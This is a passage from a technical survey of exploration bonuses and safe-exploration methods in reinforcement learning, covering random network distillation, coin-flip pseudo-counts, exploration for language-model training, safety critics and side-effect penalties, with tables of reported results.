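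To explain why this works, Machado and colleagues analyse a slightly altered version that treats every state as having one extra, imaginary transition that leads nowhere. For a state with n visits, the norm becomes

1 + γ · n/(n+1) · (average norm of the states that followed).

The norm depends on a state's visit count n through the fraction n/(n+1), which approaches 1 as visits accumulate. It also depends on the states that follow. With γ at 0.95, a state visited once has a norm of about 10.5 if it leads to thoroughly explored states, and about 1.5 if it leads to a state the agent has never left. This is useful for exploration because it draws the agent towards states that border unexplored ones, but it is less useful for safety, which requires the state's own count.

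The theorem linking the norm to visit counts is correspondingly loose. It places (1+γ) minus the norm between γ/(n+1) − γ²/(1−γ) and γ/(n+1), where n is the visit count. At γ = 0.95, these bounds are about 18 apart, while γ/(n+1) never exceeds 0.95.

The experiments are more persuasive. On RiverSwim, the standard learner Sarsa collected a total reward of about 25,000 in 5,000 steps without the successor bonus and 1.2 million with it. A version that plans with a learned model collected 3.1 million, close to the 3.3 million for MBIE, a relative of MBIE-EB that uses explicit counts.

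For Atari games, a neural network learns features of the screen and predicts their discounted sum over future steps. As with bisimulation, the network could make every prediction correct by setting all features to zero. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues stop the loss on these predictions (the successor loss) from changing the features, and train the features partly by predicting the next screen.

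| Average score after 100 million frames | No bonus | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | Pseudo-counts (PixelCNN) | Successor bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 29.5 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| Gravitar | 1,078 | 200 | 275 | 457 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,942 | 1,672 | 1,395 |
| Private Eye | 113 | 33 | 14,386 | 104 |
| Solaris | 2,245 | 1,147 | 2,279 | 1,890 |
| Venture | 1,220 | 0 | 856 | 1,349 |

The successor bonus clearly helped only on Montezuma's Revenge, and the agent did worse with it on Gravitar. When Machado and colleagues removed the screen prediction, the score on Montezuma's Revenge fell from 1,395 to 100. The successor representation does not require rewards, but in this agent it depended on features learned by predicting pixels. Those features can miss small objects for the same reason that features learned by reconstruction can.

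### Choosing goals that are new and within reach

Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, use successor values to decide where an agent should go next. Their score for a goal g, seen from state s, is

SUN(g|s) = V(s,g) / n_g,

where n_g is the goal's visit count. V(s,g) is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach the goal. It is close to 1 for a nearby goal and 0 for one the agent can't reach.

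Suppose γ is 0.95. A square five steps away with ten visits scores 0.77/10, or 0.08. A square thirty steps away with two visits scores 0.21/2, or 0.11, so the robot heads for the distant one. A square behind a locked door scores zero, however few visits it has had. If V falls below what it was when the robot chose the goal, the robot picks another, which lets it abandon goals that have become unreachable.

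Yang and colleagues tested SUN on grid worlds and simulated control tasks. Averaged over training, it covered 86 percent of the space, compared with 79 percent for AdaGoal and 74 percent for DISCOVER, two methods that judge novelty by how much several value estimates disagree. In two grid worlds with unreachable areas, choosing goals by reachability as well as novelty led to unreachable goals about an eighth as often as using novelty alone.

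A state that is easy to reach isn't necessarily safe, though. The formula has no term for harm, so a stairwell that the robot can easily reach and has rarely visited gets a high score. The formula also ignores the states on the way to the goal.

SUN doesn't determine which states to merge, either. Its pseudo-count is the number of stored states within a fixed radius, with distance measured over two to eight quantities such as position and speed. Yang and colleagues say that such counts, like exact ones, provide no useful signal for images. To use SUN with a camera, the robot would first need a representation that makes distances between images meaningful.

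## Using features fixed in advance

The encoders described so far learn from a training task, such as reconstructing images, inferring actions or predicting rewards. Each task can teach an encoder to leave out something important. Some researchers skip this training and measure novelty with features from a network that has random weights or was already trained on different data.

Fixed features can work because even an untrained neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, as SimHash's random planes do. They are available before the agent's first step, don't drift, and can't collapse to a single latent state while every reward is zero. Their drawback is that nobody has chosen which differences between states they capture.

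*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier study in which an agent earned a bonus for failing to predict the features of the next observation. In that study, random features typically worked as well as any others.

### Predicting a random network

Random network distillation goes further and drops the prediction of the next observation. It works as follows:

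1. The program creates a target network f with random weights and never changes it.
2. It creates a second network f̂, the predictor, whose weights it will train.
3. For each observation x, the agent receives the bonus ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².
4. The program trains the predictor to reduce this error on the observations the agent has collected.

The target's arbitrary output gives the predictor something to learn for each observation. The predictor's error is small on observations similar to many it has trained on, and usually large on others.

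Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images the same. The error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training data grew. So an image could count as familiar even if the predictor was not trained on it, as it should with a visit count shared across similar states.

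The inputs need careful scaling because a frozen target can't adapt to them. If the inputs are all nearly the same, the target's output hardly varies and carries little information about them. The program therefore normalizes each input using its running mean and standard deviation, then clips the result to between −5 and 5.

### What the error measures

A prediction error can be high because there is too little similar training data, the thing predicted is random, the predictor lacks the necessary information or capacity, or training fails to find the best predictor. Only the first of these is novelty. Random network distillation removes the second and third, since the target is a fixed function of the observation and the predictor can represent it, but training can still fail to find the best predictor.

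A television showing static can still distract the agent even when the target has no randomness. The target output for each picture is fixed, but the predictor has never trained on that exact picture. Whether its error fades depends on how well it generalises from old static to new.

The error isn't a visit count either, because the same number of visits can give almost any bonus, depending on the learning rate. Suppose the predictor is a table, and each visit to a state moves that state's entry a fixed fraction (the learning rate) of the way towards the target. If the fraction is 10 percent, the squared error falls to 12 percent of its starting value after ten visits and to less than a billionth after a hundred. If it is 1 percent, the squared error falls to 82 percent after ten visits and 13 percent after a hundred. Burda and colleagues also divide the bonus by a running measure of how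 much the agent's total bonuses vary, so its size depends on what else the agent has found.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it, to make the bonus more consistent. This allows a precise analysis of how the bonus shrinks. However, the analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, while a neural network gives similar states similar distributions, which is how states share experience.

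### Scores, skulls and keys

The next table compares random network distillation with PPO, the standard learner it builds on. It also includes a control that predicts the random features of the next screen from the current screen and action. Most runs lasted about 2 billion frames, twenty times as many as in the Atari runs of Machado and colleagues, so the scores aren't directly comparable with theirs.

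| Average score at the end of training | PPO, no bonus | Predicting the next screen | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

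The control shows why it helps to predict the current observation. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent that predicted the next screen ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so the agent couldn't know whether one more step would take it into the other room. This prediction error never went away, so the agent kept earning reward from it.

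With no game reward, an agent that followed only the distillation bonus regularly found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. It explored most when its expected future bonuses continued past the end of a game. Burda and colleagues argue that an agent whose future bonuses stop at "game over" may become too cautious to try a difficult manoeuvre. Dying in a video game only means having to start again, but the same caution would be appropriate for a robot at the top of a stairwell.

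Their trained agents kept interacting with dangerous objects once they had collected the rewards they could reliably get. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The bonus encourages the agent to repeat them because nothing in it represents harm.

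The method also works poorly for plans whose rewards come much later. To finish the first level, the agent has to save two of its four keys for the last two doors and give up the immediate rewards for opening easier ones. The bonus for saving keys was too small to offset that loss, and the agent only rarely stumbled on the strategy.

### Counting with coin flips

Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to get an actual count from a trained network. Suppose the program flips a fair coin each time the agent visits a state, and records +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Call the results c₁ to cₙ and their average z. Then

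E[z²] = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[cᵢcⱼ] = n/n² = 1/n.

The product of two different flips is as likely to be +1 as −1, so it averages zero. That leaves the n terms in which a flip is multiplied by itself, each equal to 1. After three visits, for example, z is +1 or −1 a quarter of the time and +1/3 or −1/3 otherwise, so the average of z² is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9, or 1/3.

The program then trains a network to predict the coin flip from the state, using squared error. Because the flips are random, the best the network can do is output the average of the labels it has seen for that state. That average is z, so squaring the output gives an estimate of 1/n without counting visits.

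One coin gives a very noisy estimate. For large n, the typical error of z² is about 1.4 times the quantity it estimates. The program therefore flips d coins per visit and trains the network to predict all of them. Averaging the d squares reduces the error by a factor of √d, so 20 coins bring it down to about 30 percent. The bonus is

√(‖f(s)‖²/d) ≈ 1/√n,

which has the same form as the bonus in MBIE-EB.

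If the agent stops moving but training continues on the same data, the coin-flip network's output settles at the average of the recorded labels, which depends on the number of visits. The error in random network distillation instead keeps falling, as though the agent were making more visits. The coin-flip network also avoids the restrictions on density models, which must output proper probabilities and train exactly once per visit.

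### Where similar states share a count

If the coin-flip network trained perfectly and had unlimited capacity, it would return the exact count of every distinct image. If a camera never recorded the same image twice, every count would be one, and familiar places would look new. A perfect predictor in random network distillation would match the target everywhere, so unvisited places would look familiar. Both methods therefore depend on networks that generalise, but not completely.

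The linear case shows what this sharing looks like. Suppose the coin-flip prediction is a weighted sum of the features φ of a state. Solving the least-squares problem gives an expected squared output of

φᵀC⁻¹φ, where C = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ.

This is E3B's elliptical bonus without its small constant λ. The coin flips provide the counting method, but states still share counts to the extent that their features overlap.

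In the full method, the network learns its own features from raw observations. But the labels are random, so the network can't learn from them that a wall clock is irrelevant or a stairwell is dangerous. The network's design, its training and the observations it has received determine which states share a count.

The network's output also tends to be close to zero for a state very different from its training data, which corresponds to a huge count even though the state is new. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a frozen random network, scaled so that its squared outputs average 1. A new state then starts with a count of roughly one, and training gradually cancels the random part. They also train the network more often on states with low estimated counts, since common states would otherwise dominate.

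In visual versions of two grid-world tasks, the coin-flip network recovered the true counts, unlike other pseudo-count methods. It also beat random network distillation on simulated control tasks with rare rewards, especially the hardest ones. On Montezuma's Revenge, it was only competitive with earlier exploration methods. When Lobel and colleagues made the outcomes of actions more random, random network distillation's performance fell faster than the coin-flip network's.

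### Optimism before the first visit

An agent can collect a novelty bonus only after it has reached a new state. MBIE-EB avoids this problem by giving untried actions the largest possible value, but an agent that sees images has no complete list of these actions. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) use random functions to make untried actions attractive in advance.

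Their method, VBE, starts with a frozen random function f(s,a) and treats it as though it were the long-run value of action a in state s. It then invents rewards that make this true. For a step from (s,a) to (s′,a′), the invented reward is

r = f(s,a) − γf(s′,a′).

When we sum these rewards along a path with the usual discounting, the second term of each step cancels the first term of the next. Only f at the starting point remains, so f is exactly the value a learner should arrive at.

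A second network learns this value from the invented rewards, just as the agent learns ordinary values from real ones. VBE runs several such pairs of networks and uses the largest error among them as a bonus b(s,a). The agent chooses the action with the highest q(s,a) + c·b(s,a), where q is its ordinary value estimate and c sets the strength of the bonus.

The bonus is high for an action the agent has never tried, because the second network hasn't yet learned its value. The learned value of one state depends on the estimate for the next, so errors in unexplored states also keep the bonus high in the states that lead to them. In random network distillation, the error at a state concerns only that state, and the agent has to learn separately that later states have a high bonus.

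Wahab and colleagues tested this on Deepsea, a triangular grid of size N in which an agent that moves at random has only a 1 in 2ᴺ chance of reaching the far corner. They removed all rewards and counted how many states each agent visited in 10,000 episodes. VBE visited every state at every grid size, including all 1,275 at size 50, and needed only one random function. Random network distillation had almost stopped finding new states after about 300.

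A control version of VBE learned f directly, without the invented rewards. It covered more states than random network distillation but fewer than the full method, so looking ahead helped. But each square in this test had its own input, so the agent never had to decide which squares were alike. The result is therefore evidence for the way VBE uses novelty, but provides little evidence about random features as a representation.

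### Beyond Montezuma's Revenge

Because so many papers report results on Montezuma's Revenge, a method can do well on it without being a good general explorer. Lobel and colleagues, citing a 2020 comparison by Taïga and others, say that the leading methods, including PixelCNN counts and random network distillation, have arguably been overfit to this game. Burda and colleagues' results on the six games they chose give some support to this view. Their bonus clearly improved on PPO in three of the games, but made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris and didn't help on Pitfall.

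VBE's advantage on Deepsea largely disappeared on Atari too. Wahab and colleagues compared four exploration methods on six games, three of them fairly easy to explore, with three runs per game. VBE beat bootstrapped DQN, which also uses several value functions, on all six. It was about even with random network distillation on Breakout, Pong and Qbert, and slightly behind it on Pitfall. On Gravitar, random network distillation was well ahead early in training but later fell back to VBE's level. None of the methods did well on Private Eye.

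Wahab and colleagues say it is hard to tell why an agent performs as it does on Atari. Changing the bonus also changes how fast it fades and how far ahead the agent plans, so scores alone can't show whether the features grouped the screens sensibly.

### Features from a language model

Random features are easy to obtain for any input, but where a large trained model exists, its features should be better, because it was trained on far more varied data than the agent will see. Several recent methods apply this idea to language models trained with reinforcement learning.

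For a language model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. Long texts almost never recur exactly, so counting them fails for the same reason as counting images. But the model computes a list of numbers, its hidden state, after every token. Texts with similar content tend to have similar hidden states, even if their wording differs.

Tuyls and others (2026) proposed a bonus based on these hidden states, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adapts it. The adapted method averages the final-layer hidden states over a response, scales the result to length 1, and reduces it to 256 numbers with a random projection. It then computes the elliptical bonus among all the responses to the same prompt. A response earns more if its features point in a direction that the others don't cover.

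The constant λ sets the granularity here. If two responses have nearly parallel features, with a cosine similarity of 0.9, then at λ = 0.01 each gets a bonus of 0.95, only slightly less than the 0.99 each would get if they were unrelated. At λ = 1, the bonuses are 0.37 for the similar responses and 0.50 for unrelated ones. Responses are compared only with others in the group generated for the same prompt, so the bonus rewards variety within that group and does not depend on what the model has tried before.

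Motwani and colleagues added this bonus to a method for training a small language model to write fiction. A frozen copy of the model compares pairs of stories on a growing list of criteria, and stories that win more comparisons get higher rewards. A second optional bonus, for usefulness, rewards stories that, when given to the model as examples, help it predict the other stories. The first two columns below give win rates against the original model, so 50 percent means no improvement.

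| | FictionBench | Creative Writing V3 | LechMazur score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |
| Exploration bonus | 60.0% | 48.9% | 82.2 |
| Exploration and usefulness bonuses | 66.0% | 51.1% | 82.3 |

In the table, the exploration bonus raised one score slightly but lowered both win rates considerably. Each FictionBench run compares only 40 pairs of stories, so some of the drop there may be chance, but the drop on Creative Writing V3 is even larger. The table looks less favourable than Motwani and colleagues' claim that the bonuses sometimes offer strong gains, especially together. These results are for an add-on to one training method, in a field where a story can easily be different without being better.

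### Coin flips on a chain of reasoning

Coin-flip counts can also use a language model's features. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) applies them to pairs of prompts and responses when training a model on preferences. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies them at every token of a model's reasoning. Its method, MERCI, attaches a small coin-flip network with 20 coins to the last hidden layer of a second copy of the language model. Before the main training, this network is trained on responses from the original model so that it starts with a rough estimate of which texts are common.

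MERCI uses the fact that adding a token to a text has only one possible result, unlike a robot's movement, so only the reward has to be learned. Zhang and colleagues use 1/n as a measure of the variance at each token, add these variances along the response, and then take the square root. If each of 100 tokens has a variance of 1, the total uncertainty is √100, or 10. Taking the square root at each token before adding would give 100, which would make long responses look far too promising.

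MERCI then limits the bonus. In the mathematics experiments, it keeps only the 30 percent of tokens with the highest bonuses, discards isolated ones, and removes material unrelated to the problem. The remaining bonus can increase the credit for a correct answer or reduce the penalty for a wrong one by at most half, so a wrong answer is still penalized even if it is new.

Zhang and colleagues tested MERCI with GRPO, a training method that compares several responses to the same question, and with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. Across six sets of mathematics problems, MERCI raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 40.5 to 42.2 percent with GRPO and from 42.2 to 44.9 percent with DAPO. The most striking gain was on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. With GRPO, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 tries rose from 50 to 60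 percent, but this is a difference of only three problems.

MERCI also helped another model write database queries in SQL. Adding it to GRPO raised accuracy from 74.7 to 78.0 percent on Spider, a set of databases unlike those in training. But the bonus restored only a small part of the variety that training had removed. With 16 tries per question, the original model solved 94.6 percent of the Spider questions, the model trained with GRPO alone solved 82.9 percent, and the model trained with GRPO and MERCI solved 85.6 percent.

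The next table shows what happened in mathematics when Zhang and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method.

| | Average accuracy | Solved in at least one of several tries |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 40.5% | 65.8% |
| Full MERCI | 42.2% | 67.4% |
| Without keeping only high, adjacent bonuses | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| Without removing irrelevant material | 38.9% | 63.8% |
| Adding square roots instead of variances | 41.9% | 66.2% |
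| Separate bonus for each token | 39.3% | 63.2% |

None of these variants replaces the language model's features with random ones, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the pretraining contributed. But the features weren't enough on their own. Without the filter for irrelevant material, the model did worse than with no bonus at all. The coin-flip network had correctly marked Python code as rare in mathematical answers, but the model couldn't run code, so writing more of it was a distraction. A person had to recognise this and write the filter, and has to reconsider it for each new task.

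## Learning danger from recorded failures

The representations described so far group observations by how they look, what the agent can affect, or what reward follows, so they separate hazardous states from safe ones only if the two differ in one of these ways. Many safety researchers prefer to train on failures directly. If the agent's records show which episodes ended in a collision or a fall, a network can learn what the states before those failures had in common, even if they looked different and led to the same reward.

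Researchers disagree about what the network should learn from these records. In this section, an unsafe state is one that counts as a failure, such as the stairwell.

### Early measures of risk

Geibel and Wysotzki defined risk in 2005 as the probability that an agent starting in a given state and following a given policy ends up in an unsafe state. A square beside the stairwell therefore has a low risk for a careful robot and a high risk for one that moves at random. The robot has to fall a few times to estimate this probability from experience.

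*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014; first published in 2012) proposed a measure of risk that doesn't require any failures. The agent starts with a baseline policy that is safe but not very good, and stores the states it passes through. The risk of a new state is 0 if the nearest stored state is less than a distance θ away, and 1 otherwise. The agent adds a little random noise to its actions to look for improvements. If this takes it into an unknown state, where the risk is 1, the baseline policy takes over and brings it back.

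This is a crude form of caution based on visit counts, in which a single visit marks a whole neighbourhood as safe. If θ is larger than the gap between a stored square and the stairwell, the method assigns the stairwell zero risk. García and Fernández assume this doesn't happen. The method also measures distance directly between sensor readings, which they concede is unsuitable for many problems. They tested it only on tasks where this distance had already worked.

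### Safety critics

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates the risk of taking an action in a given state. It learns like an ordinary value estimate, with costs in place of rewards. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, train theirs to minimise the average of

½ (Q(z,a) − [c + γQ(z′,a′)])²,

where z is the latent state, a is the action, c is 1 if the step violated a safety rule and 0 otherwise, and z′ and a′ are the next latent state and action. The critic first learns to predict a cost one step ahead. The states before that then inherit part of its estimate, so the warning spreads backwards. With the discount factor of 0.995 used here, a certain cost 100 steps away still adds 0.61 to the estimate.

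If an episode ends at the first failure, the critic's output is the chance of failure, discounted for how far in the future the failure is. If the agent can incur costs repeatedly, the output is an expected total cost and can exceed 1.

Safe SLAC (Hogewind et al.) trains the policy to maximise the estimated reward minus λ times the estimated cost, whereas some other methods block any action whose estimated risk is too high. The weight λ rises after training episodes that exceed the cost limit and falls after the others. Earlier work set λ using the critic's estimates, but in these experiments those estimates were so biased that the agent never learned a safe policy. A critic's estimates can therefore be good enough to compare actions but not to determine whether the policy as a whole is safe.

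Safe SLAC works from camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. Its encoder learns by predicting the next image, the reward and the cost, so it is more likely to represent hazards that it might omit if trained on image error alone. On six simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode, it learned safe policies in nearly all cases. It slightly exceeded the limit on one task, where making λ adapt three times as fast reduced both the cost and the reward. On another task, in which the robot has to push a box that blocks its camera, the policy stayed safe but made little progress.

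### Counting the steps to a failure

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single number can't capture a state's risk, because a failure might be one step away or thirty. Its steps-to-cost model predicts a probability for each possible number of steps to failure.

The labels come from finished episodes. If the robot falls down the stairwell after five moves, the five states before the fall get the labels 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the episode ends without a failure, every state in it gets the label H, the longest distance the model considers. H was 80 steps in two of the navigation tasks and 40 elsewhere. For a state s with label δ, the training loss is

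−log p_δ(s),

where p_δ(s) is the probability the model gave to that label. On a small grid, the model that minimises this loss reports how often each label occurred. If the robot has crossed a square ten times and fell two steps later on three of those occasions, the model gives a probability of 0.3 to "two steps" and 0.7 to H. It would give the same answer for 300 falls in 1,000 crossings, so its output doesn't show how much evidence there is.

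The model groups the distances into bins of four steps, which leaves 10 or 20 numbers. The agent receives these numbers alongside its sensor readings or, if it uses a camera, alongside the encoded image. Nothing blocks a risky action. The policy has to learn how the numbers relate to its reward.

Mani and colleagues first tested whether such information would help. In Island Navigation, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and entering the water ends the episode with a penalty. The agent sees an image of the whole grid, and each episode uses one of four maps. A standard DQN agent soon gave low values to every state, even those far from water, and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. A second DQN agent also received the distance to the nearest water. It learned to give low values only to squares beside the water, explored more of the island,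 and found the best route.

This test used the exact distance, so it shows the value of perfect safety information rather than that of a learned model. In the main experiments, the model started untrained and learned alongside the policy. The next table compares four algorithms that train under a cost limit, without and with the steps-to-cost model.

| Without → with steps-to-cost | CPO | TRPO-PID | SauteRL | CRPO |
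|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen: return | 4,154 → 7,176 | 4,809 → 5,963 | 3,831 → 4,094 | 7,893 → 8,800 |
| Robot hand: pens dropped in training | 6,667 → 4,797 | 6,629 → 5,311 | 9,100 → 6,316 | 5,752 → 4,626 |
| Driving: success rate | 9% → 47% | 8% → 12% | 8% → 15% | 22% → 53% |
| Driving: total cost in training | 2,715 → 1,997 | 2,471 → 2,001 | 10,170 → 8,682 | 2,966 → 2,889 |
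| Reaching a goal: return | 6.3 → 11.6 | 3.0 → 7.3 | 3.6 → 4.5 | 7.5 → 10.5 |
| Reaching a goal: cost per 100 steps | 1.61 → 1.49 | 1.09 → 1.07 | 1.08 → 1.05 | 1.58 → 1.51 |

Every figure improved, as did the return and cost on a fourth task, in which the agent had to press buttons. Results varied widely over the five runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but such a consistent pattern is hard to explain by chance. The gains in safety are less impressive than the gains in reward, since the number of dropped pens fell by only 20 to 31 percent.

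The model also helped when the agent learned from camera images. On the goal-reaching task, it raised CPO's return from 2.5 to 8.1 and reduced its cost from 2.0 to 1.7 per 100 steps.

Another experiment compared different kinds of safety information. Giving CPO the expected chance of failure under its current policy didn't help, probably because CPO already estimates this. Giving it a distribution over distances helped, especially when the model learned from a mixture of recent policies rather than only the current one. Data from several policies cover more of the environment, and the resulting predictions change less when the policy changes.

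Mani and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of measuring danger in steps. Suppose the robot enters a long one-way corridor that ends in the stairwell. It can no longer avoid the fall, but the model classifies the entrance as safe because the fall is still many steps away.

### Separating safe states from unsafe ones

A contrastive method uses labels to shape the latent space itself. Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, label a state as dangerous if it is a failure or if a single action could lead to one. For two observations whose latent states are a distance D apart, the loss is

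- D² if both are safe or both are dangerous
- max(0, 10 − D²) if one is safe and the other dangerous.

A mixed pair at distance 2 therefore has a loss of 6, and training pushes the two apart until the distance reaches about 3.2. This loss alone would be lowest if all safe observations shared one latent state and all dangerous ones shared another. The encoder also learns to reconstruct the image, which discourages it from discarding all other information.

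The method is a simple latent safety filter. While exploring, the agent stores the latent states of up to 100 dangerous observations. At each step it compares its current latent state with ten of them, and if the average distance is below 2.5, it checks its next action using values learned on related tasks. If the action's value is below the average for that state, the agent usually picks other actions at random until one passes.

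An older method applies this action check in every state. But unless all actions are equally good, at least one is below average, even in the middle of an empty floor. Doan and colleagues argue that the check therefore stops the agent from exploring in safe states.

The comparison used three MiniGrid maps, where the agent has to cross one, two or three strips of lava and gets a reward only at the goal. With the older method, the agent stayed near the start and never earned any reward. With the contrastive check, it reached the goal on all three maps and earned more than with any other method on the maps with one and three strips. It entered the lava much less often than agents with no safety mechanism, but more often than the agent with the older method, which hardly moved. Each method had only three runs, and the results varied a lot on two of the maps.

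The encoder was trained only on the map with one strip, but it also separated safe from dangerous observations on the other two. All three maps use the same colours and shapes, so this result doesn't show whether the encoder would recognise a different kind of hazard.

### Cells built around failures

Other methods sort states into explicit cells, which people can inspect more easily than a latent space. *SMARLA*, by Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), monitors a trained agent and predicts whether the current episode will end in a failure. It merges states by their optimal values, one of the five levels of abstraction described earlier. In practice, it uses the agent's own value estimates and rounds them up to a multiple of a chosen step size. Two states share a cell if their rounded values agree for every action.

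The training data are episodes labelled safe or unsafe. For each episode, the monitor lists which cells the agent visited, ignoring their order, and a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) learns which cells tend to precede failures. As the agent runs, the monitor updates its prediction at every step and raises an alarm when the upper end of its confidence interval for the chance of failure passes 50 percent.

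| 1,000 test episodes per task | States before merging | Cells | Failures predicted | False alarms | Share of episode left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 424,962 | 1,659 | 99 of 99 | 11 | 71% |
| Mountain-Car | 247,035 | 13,171 | 132 of 132 | 2 | 77% |
| Highway driving | 115,730 | 136 | 40 of 59 | 46 | 45% |

The early warnings are encouraging, but Zolfagharian and colleagues let every episode run to its end, so they didn't test whether intervening would have prevented the failures. The monitor did worst in highway driving, where the agent sees other cars only within a limited range.

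Merging states by value works here partly because the agent loses reward when it fails in any of these tasks. In Mountain-Car, for example, it loses 200 points for leaving the track. Without such a penalty, dangerous and harmless states could share a cell.

Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, use recorded failures to decide how to group states. They cover the state space with boxes, and every unsafe state the agent has found must lie in a box marked unsafe. Up to a set share of the safe states (5 or 15 percent in the experiments) may also fall in unsafe boxes. If the robot falls down the stairwell once, that square must therefore be marked unsafe and can't be averaged with the safe squares around it.

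The method then uses the boxes as follows:

1. A statistical test monitors how often the agent fails. If the rate is too high, the program pauses exploration.
2. The program estimates the transition probabilities between boxes and searches for a counterexample, which is a smallest set of boxes and actions that still makes failure too likely.
3. The agent replays recorded transitions from the counterexample and receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe box.
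4. Exploration resumes with the new action values. The agent can still take any action, but it is less likely to repeat those that led to failures.

The next table compares this method with the same learners without counterexamples, averaged over ten runs.

| | Episodes without a failure | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 30% → 57% | 0.92 → 0.99 |
| FrozenLake | 34% → 44% | 0.55 → 0.59 |
| HybridGrid | 55% → 69% | 0.75 → 0.78 |
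| MarsRover | 68% → 78% | 0.95 → 0.86 |

The method increased the share of safe episodes by an average of 40.3 percent in relative terms. Ji and Filieri's summary incorrectly describes this figure as the average reduction in violations. The share of episodes with a failure fell by about 29 percent, as calculated from the same results.

The boxes also reduced DiscreteGrid's 3,200 states to 30 boxes. However, the method assumes the whole environment is safe until the agent finds otherwise, which is the opposite of García and Fernández's rule. The method reduces repeated failures but gives no protection against the first one.

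### Harm that can't be undone

Some damage matters even though nobody has labelled it as a failure. A robot rewarded only for reaching its dock may knock over a vase on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the fact that such damage makes some states unreachable. Once the vase is broken, the robot can't reach any state in which the vase is whole.

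Let R(s;x) be how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, discounted by the number of steps as in SUN. If γ is 1, it is simply the chance of ever getting there. The penalty for being in s instead of a comparison state s′ is

(1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(s′;x) − R(s;x), 0),

which is the average loss of reachability over all states. Suppose the robot can knock over two vases beside the sixteen-square floor. There are 64 states, one for each combination of position and intact or broken vases. With γ at 1, breaking one vase puts 32 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both puts 48 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. A simpler measure, which asks only whether the agent can get back to the comparison state, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases. After breaking one vase, the robot would have no reason to spare the other.

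The choice of comparison state matters just as much. If it is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including those that people make. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the comparison is with a world where the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt has a reason to put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted. They therefore compare the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in its last step. They also simulate what follows from both states, so that delayed harm still counts. In small grid worlds, relative reachability with this comparison avoided all of these problems.

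The method is hard to scale because R needs a value for every pair of states, which is 4,096 values for the 64 states above and far too many for camera images. A related penalty, attainable utility, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn each of a set of auxiliary rewards. Turner and others showed in 2020 that a single learned auxiliary reward can replace the set. The agent then has to learn only one additional value function, but it isn't penalized for damage that doesn't affect its ability to earn that reward.

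### Failures have to happen first

The common objection to learning from failures is that the failures have to happen first. García and Fernández make this point about random exploration, which can identify a harmful state only by visiting it. In the results above, even with the steps-to-cost model, the robot hand dropped the pen more than 4,600 times with every algorithm. Failing that often is acceptable in a simulator but not for a robot near a stairwell.

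To avoid early failures, the agent can start with a baseline policy, as García and Fernández's does, or with human demonstrations. This works if the baseline is safe and the distance measure is good. But it also keeps the agent close to what it already knows, so the agent may never find a much better policy further away.

Another reply is that the failures can happen elsewhere, such as in a simulator or on an earlier task. Mani and colleagues trained their steps-to-cost model on the button task and used it unchanged on the goal-reaching task. The agent learned faster and met its cost limit sooner than CPO did without the model. By the end of training, though, it did worse than an agent whose model had learned on the new task from scratch, because the hazards were arranged differently. Further training on the new task closed the gap but caused new failures there. The contrastive method also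 relies on earlier failures, and two of its three test maps were among those used to learn its action values.

Defenders of this approach can also accept that some failures are unavoidable and try to learn more from each one. A single fall gives the steps-to-cost model a label for every state that led up to it, and Ji and Filieri's agent can replay the same fall many times without leaving the simulator. This makes sense when failures are frequent and do little damage, but it doesn't help when the first failure would destroy the robot.

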